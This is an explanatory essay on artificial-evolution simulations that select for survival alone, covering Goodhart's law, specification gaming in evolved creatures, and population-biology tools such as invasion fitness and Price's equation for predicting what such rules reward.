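# When survival is the only objective: what simulated populations evolve to do when no goal is written down

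## What it means to select for survival alone

Artificial evolution is evolution run inside a computer. The agents in a simulated population inherit instructions, copying introduces small errors, and some lines leave more copies than others. The philosopher Daniel Dennett has argued that evolution happens wherever there is replication, variation and competition, so it can happen in a program as well as in DNA. Engineers use artificial evolution to search for designs, such as a stable gait for a legged robot. Researchers in artificial life, the field that builds lifelike systems in software, use it to study evolution.

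In most programs that simulate evolution, the designer writes down a score for what counts as good, and the program breeds from the agents that score well. A smaller family of simulations has no score. Agents eat, spend energy on staying alive and breeding, and die, and whatever leaves copies persists. This is survival-only selection. Anyone who builds such a world would like to know what the population will evolve to do. A more awkward question is how anyone could judge the result to be wrong when nobody wrote down what would be right.

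### A world with food and no score

Pichler and Cañamero (2008), in *Evolving Morphological and Behavioral Diversity Without Predefined Behavior Primitives*, built a simulated world. It is a flat square, 100 units on a side, whose edges wrap round, so an agent that leaves on the right comes back on the left. Energy sources and obstacles, 35 of each, are scattered over it. The energy sources shrink as agents feed and grow back at a constant rate. Each agent is a disc with a size, a solidness, a few sensors and a few small jets around its rim, and a neural network (a web of simple computing units joined by weighted links) that connects the sensors to the jets.

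Energy is the only currency. At every time step the program updates each agent's store, $l$:

$$l_{t+1} = l_t + \Delta e_t - \Delta d_t - C_s - C_{o,t} - C_{a,t}$$

Here $\Delta e$ is the energy the agent has eaten and $\Delta d$ the energy it has lost in collisions. $C_s$ is the fixed amount of energy its body and network use, $C_o$ the energy used by activity in the network, and $C_a$ the energy used in firing the jets and putting energy aside for offspring. An agent that dies leaves a corpse, which others can eat before it decays.

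Reproduction also requires energy, which an agent can move from its store into a separate reserve. When the reserve reaches a threshold, the program places an imperfect copy next to the parent, perhaps with an extra sensor or different wiring. Agents don't have to reproduce. But selection cannot drive breeding down to zero, even though, as Pichler and Cañamero point out, breeding uses the parent's energy and puts a competitor beside it. Selection works through reproduction, and in a world where chance kills individuals, a line that never breeds dies out.

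Most agents with random bodies and wiring die before they can breed, so the program adds new random agents whenever the population drops below 15. It stops adding them once the population sustains itself, which happened in 76 of 85 runs. The populations then evolved differently from run to run. Some consisted of "drifters", small light agents with one working jet that cannot steer but slow down where there is food. In others, the agents turned towards food, changed course near obstacles, or did both.

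In an evolutionary algorithm with a fitness function, by contrast, the program chooses which agents to copy using an explicit score written by the designer. For a legged robot, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) suggests scoring each controller by how far the robot walks before it falls. The program measures every controller, breeds from those that got farthest, and repeats, which the paper compares to the work of a horse breeder. To breed two agents, the program typically cuts their genomes at matching random points, joins sections from each, and then alters a small part at random, as *Towards the evolutionary emergence of increasingly complex advantageous behaviours* (Channon and Damper, 2000) describes. The program guarantees that one generation replaces another, whereas in Pichler and Cañamero's world the agents have to bring that about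 themselves, and in nine runs they never did.

Channon and Damper call the two arrangements artificial and natural selection, but the distinction is not sharp. They discuss a 1987 system by Sannier and Goodman in which each individual has a "strength" that rises when it eats and falls with time. An individual reproduces when its strength is above one threshold and dies when it is below another. Some individuals became farmers, which stayed on one of two patches of food, and others became nomads, which circled the world to reach each patch in its summer. The nomads needed the farmers because a patch that nobody grazed lost its yield. Channon and Damper treat strength as an artificial fitness score working alongside natural selection, though it is hard to distinguish from plain energy. A workable test is whether any line of the program ranks agents against one another and picks the winners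 for copying. By that test, Sannier and Goodman's system and Pichler and Cañamero's both select for survival alone.

### Why researchers dropped the score

Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, made the best-known case for selecting for survival alone when he introduced Tierra, a world of self-copying computer programs. He objected that in an ordinary evolutionary simulation, the genome is data that the simulator copies if it passes a test the designer chose beforehand, so the organisms "are not free to invent their own fitness functions". Once organisms do their own copying, they can also succeed by exploiting one another, in ways no designer would have thought to score. Ray started from a single ancestor that could only replicate, and reported that parasites, immunity to parasites, and cheating evolved.

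Channon (1996) gave a different reason in *The Evolutionary Emergence route to Artificial Intelligence*. He wanted to evolve intelligence but thought that nobody could specify what it is, so nobody could write a score for it. He and Damper later argued more generally that artificial selection can select only for what somebody has specified, so anything truly new in an evolving population must come from the interactions among its members.

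The standard illustration of this argument is a failed 1996 experiment in which Zaera, Cliff and Bruten tried to evolve schooling, where many fish move as if they were one body, in simulated fish. They needed a score that would rise as the fish came closer to schooling. An obvious source was Boids, Craig Reynolds's program that produces convincing flocks by having each simulated bird follow three simple rules about its neighbours. According to *Evolving Collective Behavior in an Artificial Ecology* (Ward, Gobet and Kendall, 2001), those rules did not fully describe a school and were insufficient as a fitness function. Zaera and colleagues found no single-number measure of schooling in the literature on collective behaviour. They concluded that writing a good score can be at least as hard as designing the controller by hand, which removes much of the point of evolving it.

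Their own favoured explanation was slightly different, however. According to Channon and Damper, they were most convinced by the argument that real schooling comes from complex interactions, which their simulation was too simple to contain. If so, removing the score would not have rescued the experiment, because the simulation would still have been too simple.

Ward and colleagues' experiment fits that reading. They put prey, predators and food into one world and let prey and predators evolve together. A prey animal gained 20 units of energy by eating and lost 1 by moving, 3 by colliding and 5 when a predator bit it. Schooling evolved even though no part of the program measured it. The program still used a score, because it ranked the pairs that had mated by the pair's average energy when choosing parents. The experiment therefore shows that a crude score in a rich world can succeed where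 an elaborate one had failed, and it has little bearing on worlds with no score. Flocking can also be scored directly, despite the 1996 failure. Other researchers have since evolved it with a fitness function built from Reynolds's rules, and got a single cohesive flock once they scored the whole group at once.

Ray's further claim, that artificial selection can never be as creative as natural selection, is harder to accept. Lehman and colleagues collected 27 anecdotes of digital evolution surprising its practitioners, many of them from systems with a fitness function. Channon and Damper discount such cases when the evolved solution exploits a property the experimenter did not know about. They argue that the novelty then lies in the experimenter's ignorance and does not count as evolutionary emergence, which makes their thesis true partly by definition. The narrower point that designers cannot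 score what they cannot specify still stands.

Even without a score, the designer still influences what evolves. Pichler and Cañamero acknowledge that the parts and dynamics a designer builds into a world restrict what can evolve there. The two researchers set their own cost constants by trial and error until each kind of cost had a similar impact. Channon and Damper say that natural selection is necessary for the novelty they seek but does not guarantee it.

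### Intent, objective and drive

A survival-only simulation has no written goal, so people who talk about its goals may mean any of three things. The designer's intent is the behaviour the builder hopes to see, stated or not. The implicit objective is the quantity, if any, that a given set of survival rules tends to increase. An evolved drive is an inherited reward or preference that steers an agent's learning and choices during its life.

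Pichler and Cañamero's drifters show that a simulation can select for something other than what its designers intended. The program occasionally moved energy sources to random places, with the stated purpose of encouraging active foraging. Drifters have only a single jet and cannot turn, so they do not forage actively. They live short lives, but their populations were larger than those of any other type, and in many runs they became established and persisted. The rules favoured whatever turned food into copies of itself, and being small and needing little energy was one good way to do that. Pichler and Cañamero also wanted diversity, and the drifters were a success for that purpose.

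The phrase "if there is one" is needed because the rules may not push any single quantity upwards. Channon and Damper stress that what counts as fit changes as the population changes its surroundings. If two species share a resource and one improves enough, the other must improve too or die out, and a trait that used to help may no longer do so.

The disc-shaped agents have no drives, in the sense of rewards that guide learning, because they do not learn or change during their lives. Where agents do learn, evolution can supply the reward they learn from, and that reward need not be survival itself. For example, *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023) lists sweetness as a reward signal that stands in for nutrition. An animal with a sweet tooth can pursue sugar without having any goal about how many descendants it leaves.

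A population can meet the implicit objective of survival very well without doing what its builder wanted, and its members can be pursuing something different from both.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

An explicit score may not capture what its designer wanted. Meeting the letter of a rule or score while missing its purpose is called specification gaming. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks and scored them on their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. According to Lehman and colleagues, he hoped for clever limbs but got tall rigid towers that fell over, some somersaulting to travel farther. Krcah later bred creatures to jump. He first scored them on the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some runs produced tall towers that never moved. He then scored the height of the block that had started lowest, and evolution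 produced a heavy head on a long pole, which toppled head first and swung its foot into the air.

Goodhart's law is the more general idea that a measure standing in for a goal stops tracking the goal once people select or optimise for the measure. The economist Charles Goodhart made this observation about monetary policy in 1975. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) counts Lehman and colleagues' anecdotes among the studies of the law. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguished four mechanisms behind it, which call for different remedies.

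*Regressional* Goodhart occurs whenever a measure correlates imperfectly with the goal. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of choosing a basketball team by height alone. Height correlates with ability, but the tallest candidates will on average be less exceptional in ability than in height.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection pushes into a range where the old relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. In a fitting anecdote from Lehman and colleagues, an evolved lens system met every formal requirement and performed twice as well as designs that earlier researchers had thought likely to be optimal. One of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick, which the requirements didn't rule out because nobody had imagined such a lens.

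*Causal* Goodhart occurs when a measure and a goal are correlated but the measure does not cause the goal. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) notes that intervening on one may then fail to affect the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, selecting for length produces longer answers of the same quality.

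*Adversarial* Goodhart requires someone who games the measure. John and colleagues recount that French officials in Hanoi in 1902 tried to reduce the number of rats by paying first for corpses and then for tails. Tailless rats soon appeared in the streets, perhaps left alive to breed, and some residents started rat farms.

How much harm a poor measure does depends on the shape of its errors. The model in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) is about as simple as a model can be:

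$$M = G + \xi$$

$M$ is the measure, $G$ is the goal, and $\xi$ is the discrepancy between them. If $G$ and $\xi$ are independent and both follow a normal distribution with mean zero, then by a standard result the expected goal is a fixed fraction of the measure, $\sigma_G^2/(\sigma_G^2+\sigma_\xi^2)$. A higher score still means a better outcome on average, but the improvement is smaller than the score suggests, and the paper finds at most a very weak Goodhart's law. If the discrepancy instead follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, enormous errors are more common than enormous successes, and the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores. Evolutionary search repeatedly selects from the top of the distribution, so it is highly vulnerable to this problem.

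### Whether survival can fail as a measure

Goodhart's law requires two quantities, a measure and the goal it stands in for. Survival-only selection seems to have only one, because survival is both the measure and the goal. In the notation above, $M$ equals $G$, so $\xi$ is zero.

A proxy can fail here only relative to what the designer intended. If $G$ is what the designer hoped for and $M$ is success in leaving copies under the rules for energy, birth and death, the discrepancy between $G$ and $M$ reappears. A degenerate strategy is then behaviour that persists under the rules but defeats the designer's intent.

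*Perpetuating evolutionary emergence* (Channon and Damper, 1998) shows how much the judgement of an evolved behaviour depends on that intent. Their world, Geb, is a grid on which each organism can turn, move, and mate with or kill the organism in front of it. In every run they had made, the first species to dominate turned in tight circles while trying to fight and breed at once. Its members mated just before they killed, and the offspring normally appeared on the far side of the victim, out of the killer's path. A builder who wanted stable partnerships would call this degenerate, but Channon and Damper wanted behaviour that keeps growing more complex, and for them it could serve as a beginning. The species left enough empty space for newcomers, and they observed one species' collective behaviour overcome another's.

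John and colleagues use the term proxy failure for any divergence of a measure from its goal, and they argue that it is a risk in every goal-oriented system. In their account, a regulator is any system with an apparent goal, which is the state it seeks to establish. Agents are whatever the regulator selects or rewards, and the proxy is the property it uses to do so. Using a proxy creates pressure that makes the proxy and the goal diverge unless something counterbalances it. Nobody has to intend any of this. The regulator in Hanoi was a colonial government, but peahens choosing among peacocks and the brain's dopamine system are also regulators.

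The objection is that natural selection has no goal to fail. Channon and Damper describe evolution in nature as having no explicit evaluation function and as working "without any long-term goal"; some behaviours persist and others die off. The four parts are therefore hard to identify in Pichler and Cañamero's world. The discs are the agents, and the energy budget is perhaps the regulator, but it has no goal. If we take its goal to be the persistence of lines, then proxy and goal are the same and cannot diverge. If we take it to be foraging, that goal belongs to Pichler and Cañamero.

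John and colleagues concede that explicit goals cannot generally be assumed in ecology, and that a peahen may act as if to maximise her offspring's fitness without representing any such aim. They argue that imputing goals is still an efficient way to account for what biologists find, a practice known as teleonomic reasoning. This seems right for the peahen, because she chooses by a cue that indicates something else, and a feeble male can in principle have a splendid tail. The same holds for mate choice or an evolved drive inside a simulation. It does not hold for selection as a whole, where no chooser is separate from the result. The account therefore covers the builder of a simulated world and the creatures in it, but the objection is correct about the selection process that connects them.

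Survival can also limit proxy failure. A University of Bonn interview about the paper (2023) cites competitive markets as one such limit, because a firm whose internal performance indicators lead it to make unusable products does not survive. Death in a simulated world constrains evolved drives in much the same way. Agents whose appetites lead them to energy leave more copies than agents whose appetites lead them away from it, at least while the world stays the same. But no comparable check ties the implicit objective to the designer's intent. A population of drifters can survive indefinitely even if the designer wanted foragers, because the designer's intent has no effect on their energy supply.

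## Working out what a set of survival rules rewards

Pichler and Cañamero found by running their simulated world that its energy rules suited drifters. A builder can often predict such a result on paper by listing the types of agent that might evolve, estimating how fast each would breed and die under the rules, and then working out how those rates would change as the world fills up. The last step is easy to forget, and it can reverse the prediction.

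### Birth rate, death rate and crowding

Let $b$ be the average number of offspring an agent produces per time step, and $d$ the chance that it dies in that step. Both follow from the rules for energy and danger. If a copy costs 50 units of energy and an agent has 0.5 units left over at each step, for example, then $b$ is 0.010. When $b$ and $d$ stay constant through life, an agent lives for $1/d$ steps on average. Biologists combine the two rates in two ways:

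$$r = b - d \qquad\qquad R_0 = \frac{b}{d}$$

The first, $r$, is a line's growth rate per time step. The second, $R_0$, is the average number of offspring an agent leaves in its lifetime.

Suppose a builder hopes to see agents search for food, and two types can arise. The forager travels, so it eats more but has more accidents. With $b = 0.010$ and $d = 0.005$, it lives 200 steps and has 2.0 offspring ($R_0$), and its growth rate ($r$) is 0.005. The sitter waits for food to appear beside it. With $b = 0.002$ and $d = 0.0008$, it lives 1,250 steps and has 2.5 offspring, and its growth rate is 0.0012. The forager has the higher $r$ but the lower $R_0$.

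The forager wins in an empty world, where its numbers double every 139 steps and the sitter's double every 578. Baldini (2015), in *The Importance of Population Growth and Regulation in Human Life History Evolution*, gives a starker example, with two strategies that each leave exactly two offspring per lifetime. One has an offspring in each of its two seasons, and the other has both in its second. After 30 seasons the early breeder makes up 99 per cent of the population, because its offspring start breeding sooner.

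But the world soon fills up, and the winner then depends on how crowding limits growth. If the program puts each newborn in a random cell and deletes it when the cell is occupied, crowding multiplies every type's birth rate by the same factor, and the sitter wins because it has the higher $b/d$. If the program instead deletes a random agent whenever the population exceeds a cap, crowding adds the same amount to every type's death rate, and the forager wins because it has the higher $b - d$.

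The sitter's only advantage is its long life. In a world full of foragers, the cap has to add 0.005 to everyone's death rate to keep numbers steady. That halves a forager's life to 100 steps, just long enough for it to replace itself. But it cuts a sitter's life from 1,250 steps to about 172, and a sitter breeds too slowly to replace itself in that time. If crowding deletes newborns instead, adults live as long as before, so the sitter keeps its advantage.

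Mylius and Diekmann (1995) found in *On Evolutionarily Stable Life Histories, Optimization and the Need to Be Specific* that a steady population can evolve towards maximising lifetime offspring ($R_0$), growth rate ($r$), or one of many other quantities, depending on how crowding acts. They illustrated this with the age at which an organism should mature. Biologists call the effects of crowding density dependence, and the paper concludes that "one cannot escape the task of specifying how density dependence limits population growth". Rohr and Loeuille (2022) write that, to their knowledge, Mylius and Diekmann were the first to show that whether evolution maximises $R_0$ or $r$ depends on crowding.

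In this example, crowding selects for $b/d$ when it multiplies a rate and for $b - d$ when it adds to or subtracts from one, whether it acts through births or deaths. If crowding doubled every type's own death rate, the sitter would win again, because doubling its low death rate adds little.

In a program that deletes the oldest agent when the world is full, for example, crowding sets a maximum age, which falls until the population only just replaces itself. Foragers can replace themselves with a maximum age of 139 steps, but sitters need about 639, so the foragers win.

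| What crowding does | What decides the winner | Forager | Sitter | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the world is still filling) | Highest $b - d$ | 0.005 | 0.0012 | Forager |
| Scales down all births | Highest $b/d$ | 2.0 | 2.5 | Sitter |
| Adds equal deaths | Highest $b - d$ | 0.005 | 0.0012 | Forager |
| Multiplies all death rates | Highest $b/d$ | 2.0 | 2.5 | Sitter |
| Removes the oldest agent | Lowest maximum age that allows replacement | 139 steps | 639 steps | Forager |

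Builders who choose one of these rules for convenience, perhaps to keep the program from running out of memory, are also choosing what will evolve. Professional theorists have overlooked this too. Baldini criticises anthropologists for assuming that a population with zero growth must maximise lifetime offspring. He shows that this is correct only if crowding multiplies fertility, or survival to breeding age, by the same factor for every strategy and every breeding age. When he changed only how crowding worked in an influential model of why humans live long and mature late, the model's conclusions no longer held.

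### Testing a newcomer in a full world

Invasion fitness is the growth rate of a rare newcomer in a world already filled by the resident type. Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (2008) treat it as the most general concept of fitness in *When Does Evolution Optimise?*, with $r$ and $R_0$ as special cases. They write it as $\rho(X, E)$, where $X$ is the newcomer's strategy and $E$ is the environment, which includes everything outside an agent that can affect its births and deaths, including other agents. The newcomer must be rare so that the residents alone determine how crowded the world is.

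We first calculate the level of crowding at which the resident's births and deaths balance, then the newcomer's growth rate at that level.

Take the rule that scales births by a factor $c$. Foragers hold steady when $0.010c = 0.005$, so $c = 0.5$. A sitter arriving in their world grows at

$$0.5 \times 0.002 - 0.0008 = +0.0002$$

and spreads. Sitters hold steady when $0.002c = 0.0008$, so $c = 0.4$, and a forager arriving among them grows at

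$$0.4 \times 0.010 - 0.005 = -0.001$$

and disappears. The sitter can invade the forager's world and the forager cannot invade the sitter's.

Under the rule that adds a death rate $m$ to everyone, a world of foragers has $m = 0.005$, and a sitter's growth rate there is $0.0012 - 0.005 = -0.0038$. A world of sitters has $m = 0.0012$, and a forager's growth rate there is $0.005 - 0.0012 = +0.0038$, so this time the forager invades.

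A builder can also use the sizes of these numbers to estimate how long a run has to be. With equal added deaths, foragers that start as 1 per cent of a full world make up half of it after about 1,200 steps. With scaled births, sitters take about 20,000 steps, or a hundred forager lifetimes, to grow from 1 per cent to half. A builder who stopped the second run after 5,000 steps would find sitters at less than 3 per cent and might conclude that the rules had produced foragers.

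Average growth does not show which type wins, because it is zero both when foragers fill the world and when sitters have replaced them. *The stagnation paradox* (Kokko, 2021) uses a decomposition from Frank and Slatkin to explain how fitness can keep improving while growth does not. The change in average fitness is the newcomers' gain over the residents in the residents' world, plus the change in the newcomers' own fitness as they take over. The sitters' gain is 0.0002, but their fitness then falls by 0.0002 because a world full of sitters is more crowded, with $c$ at 0.4 instead of 0.5, so the total change is zero.

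Kokko's real example is a long-running experiment in which populations of the bacterium *E. coli* have evolved in flasks for more than 70,000 generations. At 20,000 generations, the evolved bacteria generally outnumbered their ancestors when the two competed in one flask, but produced fewer cells than the ancestors when the two were grown separately. It is therefore better to compare early and late agents from a simulation in one shared world.

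The same reasoning works for rules that fit neither simple case, provided that a single number measures crowding and more crowding is worse for every type. Each type has a level of crowding at which its population neither grows nor shrinks. The type with the highest such level wins, because it can still grow when crowding is too high for the others to. Baldini describes Charlesworth's version of this rule, in which the strategy whose population settles at the largest size wins.

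Suppose, for instance, that crowding runs from 0 in an empty world to 1 in a packed one, and that crowding of $x$ multiplies births by $1 - x$ and adds $ax$ to every death rate. With $a = 0$, the forager breaks even at a crowding of 0.5 and the sitter at 0.6, so the sitter wins. With $a = 0.001$, the forager breaks even at 0.45 and the sitter at 0.40, so the forager wins. The winner changes at about $a = 0.0005$, or one extra death per 1,900 agents per step in a packed world. Few builders would notice a change that small, and a food shortage can easily cause it, since hungry agents breed less and starve more.

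Dangers unrelated to crowding can also change which strategy wins. If a random accident kills one agent in a thousand at each step, the forager's $b/d$ falls from 2.0 to 1.67 and the sitter's from 2.5 to 1.11, so the forager now wins under scaled births. The accident doesn't change the winner under equal added deaths, because it lowers both growth rates by the same amount. Dańko, Burger and Kozłowski (2017) found in a more detailed model that such background deaths alter ageing, growth, adult size and age at maturity, provided crowding acts on fertility or on the deaths of the young.

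Invasion fitness does not always predict whether newcomers will spread. Metz and colleagues assume a resident population large enough that the newcomers have no noticeable effect on it at first. Pichler and Cañamero's program placed each copy next to its parent, so even a rare type lived among its relatives, which can make the calculation wrong. In some such cases, biologists can instead add up an agent's effects on its relatives. Luck can also wipe out a small number of newcomers even when their expected growth is positive.

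### When an intended trait rises

Often a builder cares about a trait that comes in degrees, such as how far an agent will travel for food, and wants to know whether the average will go up. An equation published by George Price in 1970 gives the change in the average over one generation:

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar{w}}$$

Here $z$ is an agent's value of the trait, $w$ is the number of offspring it leaves, and a bar marks an average over the population. The covariance $\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)$ is the average of $w \times z$ minus the product of the averages of $w$ and $z$. It is positive when agents with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring. In the last term, $\Delta z$ is the average trait value of an agent's offspring minus the agent's own value, and $\mathrm{E}$ is the average over all agents.

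If offspring have the same trait value as their parents on average, the last term is zero and the average trait value rises exactly when the covariance is positive. For example, suppose three equally common types have trait values 0, 1 and 2 and leave 0.8, 1.2 and 1.0 offspring respectively. The average trait value and the average number of offspring are both 1. The average of $w \times z$ is $(0 + 1.2 + 2.0)/3 = 1.067$, so the covariance is 0.067 and the average trait value rises from 1 to 1.067.

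If we remove the type with trait 0 and make the other two equally common, the average trait is 1.5, the average number of offspring is 1.1, and the average of $w \times z$ is 1.6. The covariance is $1.6 - 1.65 = -0.05$. Dividing by 1.1 gives a change of about -0.045, so the average trait falls to about 1.455. The rules and the remaining types' offspring numbers are the same as before, but the trait now falls because the population no longer includes the type with trait 0, which had made a higher trait look useful.

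A run that starts with all three types goes through both phases by itself. The trait's average rises for five generations to about 1.18, then falls back towards 1 as the middle type takes over. A builder who wanted the trait as high as possible and checked after five generations would think the rules were working, although they never favoured the type with the highest value.

The forager and the sitter show the same reversal when crowding scales births. Foragers have a trait value of 1 and sitters have 0. For agents that live alongside their offspring, growth rate replaces $w$ in the covariance. The forager's growth rate exceeds the sitter's by $0.008c - 0.0042$, which is positive when $c$ is above 0.525. Foraging therefore spreads while the world is filling. Once foragers have filled it, $c$ has fallen to 0.5 and foraging slowly declines.

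The last term of the equation matters when copying errors tend to change a trait in one direction. Random changes to a neural network that finds food well are more likely to harm that skill than improve it. If each copy in the three-type example lost 0.1 of the trait on average, selection would raise the average by 0.067 in the first generation and copying errors would lower it by 0.1, so the average would fall even though selection favoured the trait.

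Price's equation is an accounting identity, so it holds for any population, but it can't be used to predict how many offspring an agent will have. That number has to come from the rules or from the program's records. A positive covariance between a trait and number of offspring also doesn't mean that the trait causes the extra offspring. Agents that travel far might also happen to have inherited bodies that need little energy, and travelling would then spread without helping any agent reproduce, much as answer length does in the example of causal Goodhart. In a small population, luck alone can produce a covariance.

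### Good and bad seasons

The calculations so far have assumed that only crowding changes a type's prospects. Many simulated worlds also have good and bad seasons, and the ordinary average of offspring per season is then a poor predictor of growth. Suppose each agent of one type leaves 3 offspring in a good season and 0.2 in a bad one, and the two kinds of season are equally likely. One good season and one bad season together multiply the population by $3 \times 0.2 = 0.6$, so it shrinks even though the average is 1.6.

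The right average for this purpose is the geometric mean. For two equally likely outcomes, it is the square root of their product:

$$\sqrt{3 \times 0.2} \approx 0.77 \qquad\qquad \sqrt{1.3 \times 1.0} \approx 1.14$$

The second figure belongs to a steadier type that leaves 1.3 offspring in a good season and 1.0 in a bad one. After ten good and ten bad seasons, a thousand agents of the risky type have dwindled to 6, while a thousand of the steady type have grown to nearly 14,000. The risky type's average of 1.6 is correct over many runs, but most of it comes from a few very lucky ones, and after 100 seasons the population has shrunk in about 97 runs out of 100. Metz and colleagues likewise use the logarithm of the geometric mean as invasion fitness when conditions vary from one generation to the next.

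Brennan and Lo (2011), in *The Origin of Behavior*, worked out which behaviour this favours. Agents in their model live for one period, choose once between two actions, leave offspring and die. Each agent takes action $a$ with an inherited probability $f$, and otherwise takes action $b$. If the actions yield $x_a$ and $x_b$ offspring in a given season, a large population with that probability grows in the long run at the rate

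$$\mu(f) = \mathrm{E}\left[\log\left(f x_a + (1 - f)\, x_b\right)\right]$$

and the value of $f$ that makes $\mu$ largest takes over.

In the simplest example, action $a$ yields 3 offspring in 60 per cent of seasons and none in the rest, and action $b$ yields 3 offspring exactly when $a$ yields none. Always choosing $a$ gives the most offspring on average, but a population that does so dies out in the first season when $a$ yields none. The most successful inherited probability of choosing $a$ is 0.6. A population with that probability multiplies by 1.8 in the more common kind of season and by 1.2 in the other. Psychologists call this probability matching. People do it when they guess the outcomes of a biased coin, although guessing the likelier side every time would win more often.

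Exact matching is a special case. According to Brennan and Lo, evolution favours a mixture whenever the average of $x_a/x_b$ and the average of $x_b/x_a$ are both at least 1. If the same seasons are good for both the risky and steady actions above, the averages are 1.25 and 2.72, so they meet this condition. The best mixture takes the risky action about 24 per cent of the time, and its geometric mean is 1.17, compared with 1.14 for the steady action alone. The population therefore grows faster when a minority takes the risky action in each season, even though that action would ruin the population if everyone always took it.

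Brennan and Lo also derive a form of risk aversion. A sure 3 offspring per season beats an even chance of 2 or 4, because $3 \times 3$ is more than $2 \times 4$. The gamble would break even only if the better outcome rose to 4.5, which would raise its average to 3.25. The rules therefore select for agents that refuse some gambles with a higher average payoff, which a builder might mistake for a fault in the agents' learning.

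These results depend on all agents sharing the same luck. If the program draws a separate random number for each agent, good and bad outcomes even out across the population within every generation, and the type with the higher ordinary average grows faster. The risky type, with 1.6, then beats the steady type, with 1.15. In the 60/40 example, always choosing $a$ becomes the best behaviour, and the population multiplies by 1.8 per generation, compared with about 1.53 for the best mixture under shared luck. Brennan and Lo calculate that this makes the population more than 3,000 times larger after 50 generations. In code, the only difference between separate and shared luck may be whether the line that draws the random number is inside or outside the loop over agents.

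The model leaves out crowding, so its populations either die out or grow without limit. To apply it to a full world, a builder has to take the geometric mean of the number of offspring that agents leave under crowded conditions. The model also assumes exact inheritance, so a behaviour that has vanished cannot return when conditions change. In a simulation with copying errors, mutation can bring the behaviour back.

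### When selection maximises nothing

In each case so far some quantity decided the winner, even if it was an unexpected one. Metz and colleagues worked out exactly when such a quantity exists. It must be possible to find one number $\psi$ for each strategy and one number $\phi$ for each environment such that

$$\mathrm{sign}\,\rho(X, E) = \mathrm{sign}\left[\psi(X) + \phi(E)\right]$$

A newcomer spreads when its $\psi$ is large enough to make up for the harshness of the environment, and nothing else about it matters, so evolution maximises $\psi$. The two main crowding rules fit this form. When crowding multiplies births by $c$, $\psi$ is $\log(b/d)$ and $\phi$ is $\log c$. When crowding adds deaths $m$, $\psi$ is $b - d$ and $\phi$ is $-m$.

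The condition has a counterpart, which Metz and colleagues call a pessimisation principle. Whenever evolution maximises some quality of the agents, it also minimises some quality of the environment, because each winning type can survive in conditions too poor for the one before it. If a single food limits all the agents and their numbers stabilise, the type that can live on the least of it displaces the rest.

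Evolution can still maximise a quantity when conditions vary. Metz and colleagues give an example in which population size may fluctuate chaotically, which is a counterexample to Baldini's view that cycles and chaos probably rule out a maximum. In the example, each type multiplies by $a f(E)^k$ per generation, where $a$ is its output in good times, $f$ falls from 1 towards 0 as crowding grows, and $k$ measures how badly crowding affects the type. Evolution maximises $\log(a)/k$, so a type with $a = 4$ and $k = 1$, which scores 1.39, beats one with $a = 8$ and $k = 2$, which scores 1.04.

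An environment that differs in more than one way that matters does rule out a maximum. The rule that scales births gives an example if we add a parasite that builds up where agents stay still. The parasite adds 0.0005 to every agent's death rate in a world full of sitters, including that of passing foragers, and is absent in a world full of foragers. Sitters now hold steady at $c = 0.65$, because both parasites and crowding limit their numbers. A forager arriving there grows at $0.0065 - 0.005 - 0.0005 = +0.001$, and a sitter arriving among foragers still grows at $+0.0002$. Each type can invade the other's world, so both persist, and no single quantity can rank them.

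Suppose instead that the extra deaths come from a predator that thrives only where foragers are common. Foragers then hold steady at $c = 0.55$, and sitters arriving among them have a growth rate of $0.0011 - 0.0008 - 0.0005 = -0.0002$. Foragers arriving among sitters, where there is no predator, still have a growth rate of $-0.001$. Neither type can invade the other, so whichever fills the world first keeps it, and two runs of the same program could end with different agents. Pichler and Cañamero's populations did evolve differently from run to run, though chance differences in which types arose could explain that too.

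Kisdi and Geritz (2016) show that if the residents affect a newcomer's growth through $n$ separate numbers, then, barring coincidences, no more than $n$ strategies can coexist. Sannier and Goodman's farmers and nomads, for instance, had two patches of food. If a builder sees two types persist side by side, this suggests that they are not both maximising the same quantity, unless they are so evenly matched that one is replacing the other slowly.

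Selection can also go in cycles. A world might contain grazers, raiders that steal from grazers, and armoured grazers that raiders cannot rob. Raiders spread among grazers. Armoured grazers spread among raiders, which find nothing to steal. Plain grazers then spread among the armoured ones, because they don't have the burden of armour, and the cycle can start again, as in rock-paper-scissors. Every newcomer is fitter than the residents it replaces, but after three replacements the population is back where it began. No quantity $\psi$ can increase with every replacement in this world, because raiders would need more of it than grazers, armoured grazers more than raiders, and grazers more than armoured grazers.

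Metz and colleagues turn these failures into a test that a builder can use without finding a formula. The builder lists the candidate types and works out the invasion fitness of each one in a world full of each of the others. With five types, that takes 20 calculations, or 20 sets of trial runs if the rules are too complicated to work out by hand. If evolution maximises some quantity, the results must show two patterns. First, if type B can invade type A, then A cannot invade B. Second, if B can invade A and C can invade B, then C can also invade A. Coexisting foragers and sitters break the first pattern, and grazers, raiders and armoured grazers break the second.

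Metz and colleagues regard a maximised quantity as "a rather special property" and suspect that it appears so often in published models because modellers, knowingly or not, build simple scenarios. Simulated worlds can be just as simple, and one with a single food and a single form of crowding may well pass the test. A world like Ray's Tierra, where programs evolved to exploit one another, is much less likely to pass, because each new parasite or defence changes what the next newcomer needs. The prediction for such a world should be a table of which types can invade which, with a new row and column added every time a new type evolves.

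## Setting the costs of copying, living and breeding

Birth and death rates depend on settings the builder must choose: how long a copy takes, how often copying goes wrong, how much parents give up to produce a newborn, where food appears, and what kills an agent. Some of these seem minor and get little thought. Several well-documented worlds show what particular choices led to, and the clearest example comes from chemistry.

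### Copying as fast as possible

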